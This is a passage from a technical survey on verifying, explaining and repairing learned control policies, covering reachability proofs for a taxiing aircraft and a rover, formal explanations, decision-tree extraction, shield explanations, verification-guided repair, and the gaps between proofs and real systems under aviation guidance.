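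In the one-dimensional example with δ = 1, the observations at x = 2 range from 1 to 3, and all of them produce −0.4. The method would show that errors within this range do not change the output, which the general bound of 0.4δ does not show.

An aircraft taxis along a runway at 5 metres per second and must stay within 10 metres of the centreline for 20 seconds. A neural network estimates its sideways position and heading from camera images, and a formula with two gains turns the estimates into a steering command. Lin and colleagues measured the network's errors on simulated test images and set error bounds that covered a given share of them. Their analysis took at most 2 seconds per setting, and they found the aircraft's starting state safe for bounds covering up to 99.68% of the errors. At 99.7% the original gains failed, but they used the same analysis to find other gains that worked.

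A rover drives around obstacles in the dark at 1 metre per second. Its position error can grow by 0.1 metres per second in each direction until it turns on its headlights. Lin and colleagues analysed a planning controller stored on a grid and a neural network trained to imitate it. The network's unsafe region was larger, partly because it imitated the controller imperfectly and partly because the computed bounds on its actions were loose. They also calculated how long the rover could safely drive in the dark from each state, and used the result to decide when to switch on the headlights.

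For the planning controller, they also ran 10,000 simulations from each grid state with random errors. The simulations missed many unsafe states that the exact analysis found, probably because random errors partly cancel out. In the one-dimensional example, random shifts between −1.2 and 1.2 usually leave the state within 1 of 0 over a few dozen steps, while the constant shift drives it past 2 in nine steps.

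In a simpler rover task with one obstacle, Lin and colleagues compared their method with NNV, a program that propagates sets. Both methods used the same network and error bounds. The table gives the volume of the region that each could not prove safe.

| Horizon (seconds) | Hamilton–Jacobi | NNV | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27.4 | 50.9 | 1.9 |
| 1.5 | 58.1 | 162.2 | 2.8 |
| 2.5 | 115.3 | 365.3 | 3.2 |

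NNV put a box around the set at every step, so much of the growing gap comes from wrapping. A tighter setting without these boxes reduced the ratio at one second from 2.4 to 2.0, but became impractical for longer horizons.

These guarantees hold only for errors within the chosen limits. For the aircraft, 99.68% of test errors were within the limits, but this is not the probability of safe taxiing. If the camera took 10 images per second and errors were independent, a 20-second run would have only about a 53% chance of staying within the limits throughout. Errors in successive images are probably related, so the true chance could be quite different. An error outside the limits would not necessarily cause an accident, but the proof would no longer apply.

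The solver also introduces numerical error because it computes Φ on a grid, with points 0.22 metres apart across the runway in the taxiing task. Lin and colleagues do not bound this error, so a state with a value barely above zero has weaker support than a sound set-based proof would give it.

### Can sensitivity scores find weak inputs?

Gradients and Q-values can help an attacker or a tester search for observation errors that make a policy fail. Many attacks follow gradients to find the small change in the observation that most alters the action or most lowers its Q-value. Kumar and colleagues also use Q-values to decide when to attack. Their attacker uses its limited number of attacks only at steps where the induced action has a much lower Q-value than the original one. In Pong, for example, an error matters more when the ball is near the paddle than when it is moving away. A violation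 found this way is a real counterexample in the simulator, even if the score that led to it is crude.

A low score does not show that an input is safe. In the attack with δ = 1.2, the decisive error comes at x = 1.98, where the policy's gradient is 0. Shifting the observation by −1.2 there weakens the push from −0.4 to −0.31, and the state leaves the safe region. The gradient is also 0 at five of the earlier states in this attack. The gradient is largest in magnitude at x = 0, yet for δ up to 1 no sequence of errors starting there does lasting harm.

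A gradient attack can fail to find a nearby observation error that would change the action a lot. An attacker maximising the squared change in the action starts from the true observation, where that change is at its minimum of zero, so the gradient is also zero and gives no direction to follow. Zhang and colleagues get around this by adding random noise to the search. They also warn that an attack guided by Q-values can fail because the estimates are poor or their gradients uninformative, so its failure is weak evidence that the policy is robust. One of their Pong agents kept its perfect score of 21 under a gradient attack, although the verifier could not certify any of its actions.

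## Can an explanation carry a proof?

A low score on a saliency map does not guarantee that an input is unimportant. A network verifier can prove that no value of the input would change the action, so some researchers use verifiers to compute explanations that are provably true of the policy. Others build policies simple enough to read and verify, or use failed proofs to work out which decisions to change.

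### Inputs that force the decision

An abductive explanation is a set of inputs that forces the decision. As long as those inputs keep their current values, the policy picks the same action whatever the other inputs are. If policy N picks action a at state v, a set E of inputs is an abductive explanation when, for every possible state x,

if xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in E, then N(x) = a.

Suppose a car's policy has three yes-or-no inputs. The car brakes if an emergency switch is on, or if there is an obstacle ahead and the car is moving fast. When all three inputs are "yes", the switch alone explains the braking, and so do the obstacle and the speed together. Both explanations are minimal, meaning that neither guarantees braking if any of its inputs is removed. The switch is also the minimum explanation, the one with the fewest inputs.

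A greedy algorithm finds a minimal explanation by starting with all the inputs and trying to remove them one at a time. To test input f, it sends the verifier this query:

Is there a state x that agrees with v on every input in E except f, and for which N(x) ≠ a?

If no such state exists, the algorithm removes f permanently; otherwise it keeps f. This takes one query per input, but the result depends on the order in which the inputs are tested. In the car example, testing the switch first leaves the obstacle and the speed, while testing the obstacle first leaves the switch. If the verifier returns "unknown", the algorithm has to keep the input, so the explanation is still correct but may be larger than necessary.

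Finding the minimum explanation can take exponentially many queries. It is often faster to look for contrastive examples, which are sets of inputs that can change the action while all other inputs stay fixed. A set of inputs is an abductive explanation exactly when it includes at least one input from each contrastive example. The car has two minimal contrastive examples, {obstacle, switch} and {speed, switch}, so its smallest abductive explanation is {switch}.

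These explanations can expose a fault. If the explanation for driving forward leaves out the obstacle sensor, the policy would have driven forward even if the sensor had reported an obstacle. But the explanations describe only the network. In the one-dimensional example, x is the only input, so the explanation is {x} both at 1.5, where the trajectory is safe, and at 2.5, where it is unsafe.

### Explaining a whole run

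Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2023), in *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems*, extend abductive explanations to a recorded run with states s₁, …, sₖ and actions a₁, …, aₖ. They describe the plant by a transition relation T(x, a, x′), which holds if x′ can follow x after action a. A k-step explanation is a list of input sets E₁, …, Eₖ such that, for all states x₁, …, xₖ,

if T(xᵢ, N(xᵢ), xᵢ₊₁) holds for every i < k, and xᵢ agrees with sᵢ on Eᵢ for every i, then N(xᵢ) = aᵢ for every i.

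Suppose the car brakes at step 1, when all three inputs are "yes". At step 2 it has slowed down but still brakes, because the switch is on. If the switch cannot change during a run, fixing it at step 1 also fixes it at step 2, so one input explains both actions.

The simplest method explains each step separately and joins the results. This is sound because the policy takes the same action in every state that matches a step's explanation, including all those the plant can produce. But the joined explanation is redundant. It lists the switch twice because the method ignores the transition relation. Another method verifies all k steps at once, as one network containing k copies of the policy. This takes the plant into account, but verification time can grow exponentially with network size.

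The incremental method needs only one copy of the network. It starts with every input fixed at every step, frees as many as possible at step 1, then at step 2, and so on. When it reaches step i, the inputs still fixed at earlier steps already force the earlier actions. The query can therefore use the recorded actions a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁ in the transition relation and run the network only for step i.

Bassan and colleagues state that the result is minimal, but under their own definition it may not be. If the method starts by freeing the switch at step 1, it has to keep the obstacle and the speed there, and then the switch at step 2. This three-input explanation is valid, but the switch at step 2 would have been enough, since it must have been on at step 1 too. The method misses this because it doesn't use later states to constrain earlier ones.

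The reverse method uses contrastive examples to search for the smallest explanation. It finds them for each step without considering the plant, then works backwards to check whether the plant allows them. At step 2, turning the switch off would stop the car from braking. The plant rules this out if step 1 stays as recorded, but allows it if the switch was also off at step 1, where the car would still have braked for the obstacle. The contrastive example for the whole run therefore contains the switch at both steps. The method would discard the altered state if no change to the earlier states made it possible.

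Bassan and colleagues tested the methods on GridWorld, in which an agent crosses a 10-by-10 grid with obstacles. The policy has eight inputs: the agent's two coordinates, the target's two coordinates, and four obstacle sensors. They explained 931 runs of up to 14 steps.

| Method | Type of explanation sought | Average number of inputs | Average time | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All steps at once | minimal | 33 | 304 s | 98% |
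| Separate steps | minimal | 34 | 1 s | 99.9% |
| Incremental | minimal | 18 | 1 s | 99.7% |
| All steps at once | minimum | 14 | 405 s | 29.8% |
| Separate steps | minimum | 35 | 4 s | 98.3% |
| Incremental | minimum | 7 | 1,396 s | 17.9% |
| Reverse | minimum | 7 | 39 s | 99.7% |

The averages cover only the runs that each method solved, so they are not strictly comparable, but the benefit of using the plant is clear. The runs had more than 40 inputs on average across all steps, and explaining each step separately kept most of them. In one run of 8 steps, five of the 64 inputs were enough to force the whole path: four of the location inputs at the first step and one sensor at the sixth.

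On TurtleBot, a wheeled robot with nine inputs, separate minimal explanations used 24 inputs on average, and incremental ones used 6. But the incremental method took almost 13 minutes on average, compared with one second in GridWorld. The networks in both tests were tiny, with two layers of 8 or 32 neurons.

Bassan and colleagues also tested whether the inputs that heuristic methods score highest are enough to force the decision, and found that they usually are not. They used SHAP and LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs at nearby inputs, to choose as many inputs as the formal explanation contained. For single decisions in GridWorld, the chosen inputs forced the action in 2% of cases for SHAP and 15% for LIME. On TurtleBot, the figures were 23% and 20%. For runs of six steps or more, neither method ever succeeded. The test is harsh, because one wrong choice is enough to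 fail it and neither method was designed to find such sets.

A k-step explanation proves only which inputs forced the actions in one recorded run, even if those actions drove the robot into a wall. It does not show whether the policy is safe, and it does not cover runs in which those inputs have other values.

### Where an action stays the same

*STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) varies the whole state instead of fixing some inputs. The method applies to policies with discrete states, such as positions on a grid. Two states are neighbours if they differ by one unit in one numerical variable or in the value of one categorical variable. The program starts from the state to be explained and visits that state's neighbours, then their neighbours, and so on, but does not continue past any state where the action changes.

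This produces a robustness region, which contains every state that can be reached through neighbours without the action changing, and the minimal counterfactuals, which are the closest states at which the policy acts differently. Both are exact, because the program runs the policy itself on every state in the region and along its border. The program needs no access to the network's weights, but its running time grows with the size of the region. For large regions, a shorter version stops once it has found the nearest counterfactuals.

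Elashkin and Grumberg compared the same policy at different stages of training in Taxi, a game about driving a passenger across a small grid. In one state, the taxi is at the passenger's location and should pick them up. The untrained policy drove into a wall, and its region had 9 states. The trained policy picked up the passenger, and its region had only 3 states, which differed only in the passenger's destination. In another state, where the taxi should drive south, the half-trained policy went north, and its region contained only that state. The fully trained policy went south, and its region had 125 states. Region size alone is therefore not a measure of quality, since a good policy should be sensitive to some changes and not to others.

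The states in a region are hypothetical variations, and the game may never move from one to another. In the one-dimensional example, the region around x = 1.5 is every x from 1 upwards, including 2.5, so an exact region for the action can contain both safe and unsafe states. However, knowing that a policy returns one action throughout a region makes reachability analysis much easier, because the program can apply that action to the whole region without bounding a network's output. Some policies are built so that their description includes these regions.

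### Policies built to be read and checked

A decision tree is a policy of this kind. Each internal node tests a condition on the state, such as whether the speed is above 3, and each leaf gives an action. Trees are hard to train directly by reinforcement learning, so *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) trains a neural network first and then a tree that imitates it.

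Their algorithm, VIPER, builds on the imitation-learning algorithm DAgger, with the network as the expert. VIPER also takes into account how costly a mistake would be in each state. It samples training states in proportion to

V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a),

which is the difference between the network's expected return and the return after the worst possible action. When a cart is balancing a pole that is nearly upright, a wrong push costs little. When the pole is about to fall, a wrong push costs all future reward, so the tree sees many more examples of such states.

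For Atari Pong, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes that matched the network's perfect score of 21, while DAgger needed 7,967 nodes. The tree's inputs were positions and speeds rather than pixels. Computing how far the inputs could change without altering the tree's action took just under 3 seconds per state. The same kind of computation for a neural network, using Reluplex, took 12 to 649 seconds at four of the states and timed out after an hour at the fifth.

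Bastani and colleagues could not prove that the tree never loses at Atari Pong, because they had no equations for the game. They wrote a simplified version in which the opponent is a wall, and extracted a tree with 31 nodes. To prove that this tree never misses the ball, they only needed to show that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. The same argument repeats from the new position, so the proof holds however long the game lasts.

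The tree had played perfectly in 50 test games, but the solver Z3 found a counterexample. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. Bastani and colleagues studied this trajectory, found a region where the tree took a clearly bad action, and added one node at the top to correct it. Z3 then proved in under 5 seconds that the repaired tree never loses. Making the paddle slightly longer also solved the problem. The original network did not fail in this case, but they had no way of knowing whether it failed in others.

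The other proofs were more limited. For a cart that moves while balancing a pole, Bastani and colleagues verified a tree with only 3 nodes, but only for the first 10 steps and using a linear approximation of the system's dynamics. For half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, the tree's reward was 4,014, about 4% below the network's 4,189. That tree has 9,757 nodes, so a person could follow one decision but hardly understand the whole policy. They report no proof about this tree.

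The loss in performance can be much larger. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that an extracted tree performs poorly whenever trees approximate the expert badly. Trees can also be larger than necessary. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees do not give the best possible trade-off between size and performance.

A proof about the tree applies to the plant only if the tree controls it. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, extract trees from the policies of several communicating agents and verify those trees. In random simulations of the original networks, they find that the verified safety properties carry over to within 0.6 percentage points. This is useful evidence about the networks, but it is statistical. Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues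 (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, learn logical rules from recorded behaviour. The same caution applies to these rules, which are easy to read but approximate the policy, so one of the proposed measures is how often they match the agent's actions.

A readable policy can still be hard to judge. The policy in the one-dimensional example is exactly a decision tree with two tests and three leaves. The safe region ends at 2, but that number appears nowhere in the tree.

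### Explaining why an action is unsafe

Explaining the safety analysis instead of the policy would make that boundary visible. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, do this for shields, which block unsafe actions. A shield is usually a huge table of allowed actions that is almost as hard to understand as a network. Their method first computes, for every state and action, the lowest probability of a violation that any policy could achieve after taking that action. It then compares these risks with a threshold chosen by the user and sorts the states into four categories:

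- **Safe:** every action has an acceptable risk.
- **Critical:** some actions have an acceptable risk and others do not.
- **Dangerous:** every action is too risky, but nothing has gone wrong yet.
- **Unsafe:** the violation has already happened.

Applying the same categories to the one-dimensional example with a threshold of zero gives a tree with four leaves. States with |x| up to 4/3 are safe, since no action between −0.4 and 0.4 can take the next state beyond 2. States with |x| between 4/3 and 2 are critical, those between 2 and 5 are dangerous, and those beyond 5 are unsafe. The tree puts 1.5 and 2.5 in different categories because it describes what the plant can still do as well as what the policy outputs.

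Rieder and colleagues explain a shield with three kinds of tree. The first assigns each state to a category and is exact for every state in the model. If the current state is critical or dangerous, a second tree shows which actions the shield allows in similar states. If the user asks why the shield blocked an action, a third tree shows possible futures in which the agent takes that action and then always makes the safest available choice. The program adds the most likely failures to this tree until their total probability reaches the threshold. In one icy grid world, where the agent sometimes slips, the threshold was 7.5%. Moving north from a certain square led to failures with a total probability of 8%, even when the agent made the safest choices afterwards.

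For a simulated highway with three lanes and variable speed, the shield's table had 232,216 entries. A single tree for the whole shield had 555 nodes, while the tree of categories had 57 and the trees of allowed actions averaged 45. In simpler cases, splitting the explanation made little difference. Good results also depend on users supplying helpful quantities, such as the distance to the nearest hole. Rieder and colleagues judged how understandable the explanations are by tree size and have not yet tested them on people. In the user studies described earlier, people sometimes felt they understood explanations that had misled them, so a small tree is promising but doesn't establish that people will understand the explanation correctly.

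These explanations show why the shield overrode the policy, but not why the policy preferred one allowed action to another.

### From failed proofs to repairs

A counterexample trajectory shows how a policy fails, but the mistake may come long before the violation. Suppose a fault made the one-dimensional policy push with only −0.1 at step 0, where x = 1.9. The next state would be 2.18. From there the policy would push as hard as it can at every step, but the state would still break the limit |x| ≤ 5 at step 17. Only a different action at step 0 could prevent the violation.

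*VESPA* (König, Marton et al., 2026) uses failed proofs to retrain decision trees. When a reachable set leaves the safe region, the program traces it backwards through the actions that led there. It starts half of the new training runs from the earlier states it finds, then verifies the retrained tree. In MountainCarContinuous, a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. In 53 of 60 attempts, the method turned a policy that had failed verification into one that provably gets the car out within 200 steps from every starting position.

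On CartPole, the average number of steps proved safe rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7, still well short of the goal of 200. Two rounds of retraining with counterexamples achieved as much as ten rounds without them. A high reward was a poor predictor of provable safety, since none of the policies with nearly perfect returns could be verified for 200 steps, and one could be verified for only 27. Some of these failures may be due to loose bounds, because the program over-approximates the reachable states.

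Retraining can change a policy anywhere, so it may also introduce new faults. ReachECO, which Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) present in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, changes only selected decisions. It works on controllers that divide the state space into small cells and return the same action throughout each cell. The procedure has four steps:

1. Compute reachable sets forwards until one of them touches the unsafe set.
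2. Search for a different action that avoids the violation. If there is none, go back one step and search for an action from which the system can stay safe for one step longer, and so on.
3. Combine the results of all these searches, and choose one action for each cell that satisfies them all and stays close to the original policy.
4. Recompute the reachable sets from the earliest step that the changes affect.

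The search in step 2 resembles a game because an action can lead to several boxes of states, each of which needs its own safe action. If different failures require different actions in the same cell, ReachECO goes further back to look for another solution.

The repaired policy is

π′(x) = π(x) + Σ_q g_q(x) Δ_q,

where g_q(x) is 1 if x is in the repaired cell q and 0 otherwise, and Δ_q is the change to the action there. Outside the repaired cells the policy is exactly the same as before. Kresse and colleagues prove that any controller ReachECO returns is safe for the verified horizon. If the sets of cells and actions are finite, the procedure always stops, though it may return "unknown".

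ReachECO can also store states from which it has shown a violation to be unavoidable. In the one-dimensional example, a program with a record that violation is unavoidable from every state beyond 2 would detect the fault after one step instead of 17. In a cruise control task, where a car must not hit the one in front, verification and repair took 163 seconds on average without this information, 29 seconds when ReachECO learned it along the way, and 3 seconds when it had the exact set from the start.

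For a larger starting set in the same task, ReachECO repaired all five trained controllers and proved that the repaired controllers avoid collisions forever. Most of the changes were close to the boundary beyond which even full braking cannot prevent a crash, although ReachECO was not given that boundary. In a comparison where ReachECO and retraining were both given the boundary, ReachECO changed 8% of the controller's decisions, while retraining the same kind of controller on its failures changed 97%.

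Kresse and colleagues also certified three controllers for spacecraft docking. Their starting region was larger than the one in the ARCH-COMP task, which no program has fully solved. Their result doesn't solve that task, because they trained their own controllers with cells and the competition uses a different network. One controller needed no repair and another needed changes to five cells. Before repair, the third failed in about a quarter of simulated runs from the starting region. ReachECO fixed it by changing 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total. Verification and repair took between 15 minutes and just over an hour.

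A repair does not always indicate a real fault. In a third task, a car steered safely around two obstacles in all 1,000 simulated runs. Reachability analysis still found a possible collision at the third step, and ReachECO changed 39 cells before the proof succeeded. The simulated car had almost never visited some of those cells. Kresse and colleagues note that the changes there may have prevented rare failures or only compensated for loose bounds.

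The method has been tested only on systems with few state variables, and searching many steps back can take a lot of computation. It also works only if the controller has cells. Marzari and colleagues mention that verifiers for ordinary neural networks can list whole regions of unsafe states, which would show engineers where to look, but changing a network's weights to fix one region can alter its actions in others.

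## What does a proof leave uncertain in the real system?

A trajectory guarantee is conditional. If the plant obeys the assumed equations, the disturbances stay within the assumed bounds and the run begins in the assumed initial set, then every trajectory meets the specification. A verifier proves this conditional statement, but only measurements can show whether a particular car or aircraft meets the conditions.

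### The plant and its disturbances

Suppose an engineer has proved, using a growth factor of 1.2, that the one-dimensional example is safe for all time from every start within 1.9 of zero. If the true factor is 1.25, about 4% higher, a full push balances the growth at 0.4/0.25 = 1.6 instead of at 2. A run from 1.7, well inside the certified region, then breaks the limit |x| ≤ 5 at step 16. The proof is still correct, but only for a plant whose growth factor is 1.2.

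The plants in the ARCH-COMP competition are much simpler than real machines. The airplane that Sasaki and colleagues describe is a rigid body with a mass of 1 in a gravity of 1. Its equations have no separate aerodynamic terms because the model combines those forces with the ones the controller sets. The single pendulum has no friction. These simplifications are harmless for comparing programs, but we learn very little about a real aircraft from a verdict on this task.

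Some proofs use a learned model of the plant, which adds a second gap between the proof and the real system. In its guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls learned models that imitate more detailed ones "another step away from reality". It asks applicants to record how accurate the detailed model is, and to identify, document and mitigate the extra uncertainty. The small drone network from VNN-COMP has both gaps, since its proofs apply to a ReLU network that approximates a quadrotor's equations. A verifier may be able to bound the difference between the network and the equations, but measuring the difference between the equations and the drone requires flight data.

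Only one of the competition's 12 tasks, steering a car to a goal, includes a disturbance on the plant, an error of at most 0.0001 in the car's acceleration. JuliaReach treats this error as an unknown constant, so its proof does not cover an error that changes during the run. A changing error can have a larger effect than a constant one of the same size. For example, a constant push on an undamped spring only shifts the centre of its oscillation, but a push of the same size that reverses in time with the oscillation makes the spring swing wider and wider.

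### The starting set and the specification

Several proofs in the competition succeeded only for a reduced set of starting states, and even the full sets can be narrow. In the quadrotor task, position and velocity vary at the start, but the angles and rotation rates are all exactly zero, so the task doesn't cover a drone that starts one degree off level.

In the car-following task, the leading car receives one fixed braking command, and the specification covers 5 seconds. Under the task's equations, the leading car's speed falls from about 32 to about 23 in that time. The period covered by the proof ends long before the cars could stop, and the proof does not cover harder braking.

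In the aircraft-advisory task, VerticalCAS, a proof does not establish that two aircraft will avoid a near mid-air collision, which means coming within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. The task starts 25 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation and checks only their vertical separation during the first 10 seconds. A violation can therefore involve aircraft that are at similar heights but still far apart horizontally, and a "verified" verdict does not cover the last 15 seconds before they lose horizontal separation.

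A written specification can also be unclear. The attitude-control task requires the system to avoid an unsafe set, but the stated aim is to show that this specification does not hold. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all verified the specification. The competition still uses plain text for its specifications, and Sasaki and colleagues suggest a standard format that would state the starting set and the property precisely.

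### Timing and the pilot's response

The single pendulum starts at an angle of up to 1.175 radians and must stay at or below 1 radian from half a second onwards. The controller passes if it holds each torque for 0.05 seconds but fails if it reacts continuously, even though continuous control might seem the safer idealisation. The failing run starts from the upper corner of the starting set.

A real digital controller also needs time to compute its action. Suppose that each action in the one-dimensional example arrives one step late, and that the first step has no action at all:

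x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t−1), with u(−1) = 0.

A state that starts at 1.9 reaches 2.28 before the first push arrives, and even a full push cannot bring it back from there. This delay shrinks the safe region from |x| ≤ 2 to |x| ≤ 1.67.

In VerticalCAS, the delay comes from the pilot. For an initial descent of 22.5 feet per second, the verdict changed from verified to falsified when the pilot picked the worst acceleration instead of the middle one. The benchmark's equations show how small the difference between the two cases is. The table follows an aircraft that starts 129 feet above the other one and assumes that the network advises against descending from the first second on. The pilot may then accelerate upwards at 8.05, 9.39 or 10.73 feet per second squared.

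| Pilot's response | Separation at 1 s | At 2 s | At 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle acceleration | 111.2 ft | 102.8 ft | 103.8 ft |
| Gentlest acceleration | 110.5 ft | 100.1 ft | 97.7 ft |
| Nothing for one second, then the strongest | 106.5 ft | 89.4 ft | 83.0 ft |

The gentlest response misses the 100-foot limit by 2.3 feet. The last row is outside the benchmark, which assumes the pilot responds at once. A one-second delay would also invalidate the safety result for an initial descent of 19.5 feet per second, which the programs verified under both rules. Separation would fall to 95.4 feet after two seconds, even with the strongest acceleration any advisory allows.

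### Arithmetic and the verifier itself

Many proofs treat the network as a function of real numbers, but a small onboard computer may store the network's weights and actions in a coarser format. If the format has steps of 1/8, the one-dimensional policy's maximum push of 0.4 rounds to 0.375. The boundary of the safe region then moves from 2 to 1.875, so a proof for starts up to 1.9 no longer holds.

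The proof also depends on the verification program, and VNN-COMP showed that such programs can have bugs. EASA (2026), a paper for aviation regulators, proposes a rule for AI-based tools that would also make sense for verifiers. A tool may need no approval of its own if somebody fully and independently checks its output, but if people rely on the output without such a check, the tool should go through a qualification process that matches the risk.

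### Controllers that use cameras

The competition's controllers receive the exact state. When a controller works from camera images, it is hard even to specify which inputs a proof should cover. A verifier can bound a network's output over every small change to the pixels of one photograph. But shadows and rain change thousands of pixels together, so the images a camera might take from one place on a runway can't be described by giving each pixel an independent range of values.

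One approach trains a second network to generate the pictures. The generator g(x, z) takes the state x and a few extra numbers z, which account for differences such as lighting, and produces an image. Connecting it to the policy gives a single network,

u = π(g(x, z)),

whose inputs are only x and z. With two state variables and two extra numbers, a verifier has to split a four-dimensional box instead of one with a dimension for every pixel. It can then propagate the bounds on u through the plant as usual. The guarantee covers only the pictures that the generator can produce, so if the generator never learned to draw snow, the proof does not cover snow. The verifier must also bound the generator's neurons along with the policy's at every step.

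The other approach replaces the image with a measured bound on the perception error, as Lin and colleagues did for the taxiing aircraft. It works for perception networks of any size because the proof doesn't involve the network's internals. But a single bound doesn't capture how the error depends on the image. If the estimates are poor only on one dark stretch of runway, the proof must allow equally large errors everywhere.

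The measured bound is also valid only for conditions like those in the test images. The one-dimensional example tolerates observation errors of up to 1 but not 1.2. If a camera's largest error is 0.9 in clear weather and 1.2 in fog, a proof that uses the clear-weather bound does not apply in fog.

### Larger policies

The competition's networks have few neurons, with at most 12 inputs and 9 outputs. A network that takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. Manganaris and colleagues observe that growing complexity has made learned robot policies useful but also seems to limit how much confidence anyone can have in them.

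Many large policies are transformers, networks that use attention to combine information from different parts of their input. Marzari and colleagues give two reasons why transformers are hard to verify. Attention and softmax are not piecewise linear, so methods built for ReLUs do not suit them well. A transformer's output also depends on a history of varying length, which a bound on one input at one moment does not capture. Policies with recurrent memory raise a related problem, because a verifier that covers a whole range of memory states may return a counterexample with a memory state that no real run could produce.

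Marzari and colleagues also report that multi-step verification of learned policies lacks standard benchmarks. ARCH-COMP partly fills this gap, but only for small networks, so it cannot measure progress on large ones.

The 2025 and 2026 work on vision-language-action models described earlier, such as *SAFE* and *SAFECAST*, tries to detect failures during a run, which is a weaker aim than a trajectory proof. Faster verifiers alone would not make such a proof possible, because an instruction such as "tidy the table" does not define a goal set. It is more realistic to prove that a safety filter keeps the robot's arm away from people. That proof requires a model of the arm and a bound on errors in locating the people.

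### Allowing for model error

The natural reply to all this is to include the uncertainty in the proof. In the one-dimensional example, add an unknown error ω to each step:

x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) + ω(t), with |ω(t)| ≤ w.

For r ≥ 1, the state stays within r of zero for all time if the worst next state from r is no larger than r. That requires 1.2r − 0.4 + w ≤ r, or

r ≤ (0.4 − w)/0.2.

With no error, r can be 2. With w = 0.1 it can be 1.5, and with w = 0.2 only 1. If w is any larger, no starting state is safe over unlimited time, because a constant error can always push the state outwards faster than the policy brings it back.

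An error bound that depends on x preserves more of the safe region than a constant bound. Suppose the engineer knows only that the growth factor is between 1.15 and 1.25. Then the error is at most 0.05|x|, which is 0.1 or less when |x| ≤ 2. The constant bound of 0.1 gives a safe region of |x| ≤ 1.5, while the bound of 0.05|x| gives |x| ≤ 1.6.

The guarantee now covers a family of plants, but it remains uncertain whether the real plant belongs to that family. Test data show only the largest error so far. Statistical methods can bound how often future errors will exceed it, but only if conditions stay the same. Marzari and colleagues list changing environments among the open problems, as well as whether a guarantee should apply to one closed loop or to a set of possible environments.

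### Monitoring the assumptions

A monitor can check during operation whether the plant still behaves as the proof assumes. In the example, it computes

x(t+1) − 1.2x(t) − u(t)

after every step and raises an alarm if the result is larger than w in absolute value. It can also check that the state is still in the certified region and that each action arrived on time.

A monitor can correctly raise an alarm too late for the policy to recover. With w = 0.02, the certified region extends to 1.9. If an unexpected disturbance of 0.2 occurs at x = 1.9, the next state is 2.08. The monitor detects the violation immediately, but the policy is already pushing as hard as it can, so the state will keep growing. An emergency actuator with a push of 0.6 could still bring the state back, since it can hold any state up to 3. Engineers therefore have to design the monitor together with whatever takes over after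 an alarm, and leave enough room between the certified region and the point beyond which recovery is impossible.

The monitor can also fail to detect a faulty sensor. Suppose every reading is wrong by the same amount e. If the plant follows the model exactly, the model error calculated from these readings is −0.2e. A monitor that tolerates model errors of up to 0.1 would therefore miss a constant sensor error of up to 0.5. Comparing the readings with those of a second, independent sensor would reveal the sensor error.

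When a system uses cameras, a monitor can look for images unlike those in the training data. EASA's *CoDANN II*, a joint report with the company Daedalean, covers run-time monitoring and the detection of such images for a system that spots other aircraft. Such a detector can make errors, so the absence of an alarm is weaker evidence than a proof.

### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument that divides a broad claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. For the taxiing aircraft, the broad claim might be that it stays on the runway in approved conditions. A reachability proof can support the claim that no perception error within the limits takes it off the runway. Image tests can support the claim that errors stay within the limits, and trials of the monitor can show whether the crew gets control back in time if errors exceed them.

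Explanations can help engineers find assumptions that nobody wrote down. If a saliency map suggests that the position estimate depends on skid marks, engineers can test the network on runways with different marks. The test is needed because the map does not establish the dependence by itself, as the experiments with altered games showed.

Explanation can also be a goal in its own right. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a case study from a partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, the British air navigation provider NATS and the University of Exeter, has explainability as its assurance goal. The agent trained in a digital model of London's air traffic control centre, and the model draws on data from more than 20 million flights. An air traffic controller who works with such an agent may need to know the reason for an instruction even when there is strong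 evidence that it is safe.

### What European aviation guidance asks for

Conventional standards for aviation software, such as DO-178, start from written requirements. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) calls such standards insufficient for AI-based systems because the development of those systems starts from data. EASA has responded to this gap with a series of concept papers. Issue 02, from March 2024, covers machine learning systems that assist people or work in a team with them. It sets out objectives for companies seeking approval but describes them as a first set, not yet definitive guidance.

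The table lists the objectives closest to formal assurance and explanation. The "operational design domain" is the set of conditions in which the learned component should work.

| Objective | What the applicant should do | How EASA expects applicants to show it |
|---|---|---|
| IMP-06 | Verify that converting, optimising and implementing the trained model has not harmed its defined properties | Specific verification methods, such as formal methods, will probably be necessary |
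| IMP-07 | Identify differences between the training platform and the platform used for verification, and assess their effects | Analysis of differences such as mathematical libraries |
| IMP-09 | Verify the model's stability | Cases with input fluctuations, such as sensor noise, throughout the domain, including edge cases |
| IMP-10 | Verify robustness in adverse conditions | Tests with edge cases, such as snow or fog for cameras, and with inputs from outside the domain |
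| LM-16 | Confirm that verification of the trained model is complete | Coverage of the whole domain for stability, and of all pairs of domain parameters for performance |
| EXP-01 | List the people, other than end users, who need explanations | Their roles, responsibilities and expected expertise |

Formal methods appear most directly in IMP-06, whose task is to compare two versions of one model. In IMP-09, "stability" means that small changes in the input do not disrupt the output, not that the system settles at an equilibrium. None of these six objectives requires a proof about all trajectories of a closed loop.

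Testing every pair of parameter values can also leave most combinations untested. Four parameters with three values each have 81 combinations, but nine well-chosen tests include every pair of values. Those nine tests could miss a failure that occurs only when fog, low sun and a wet runway are all present.

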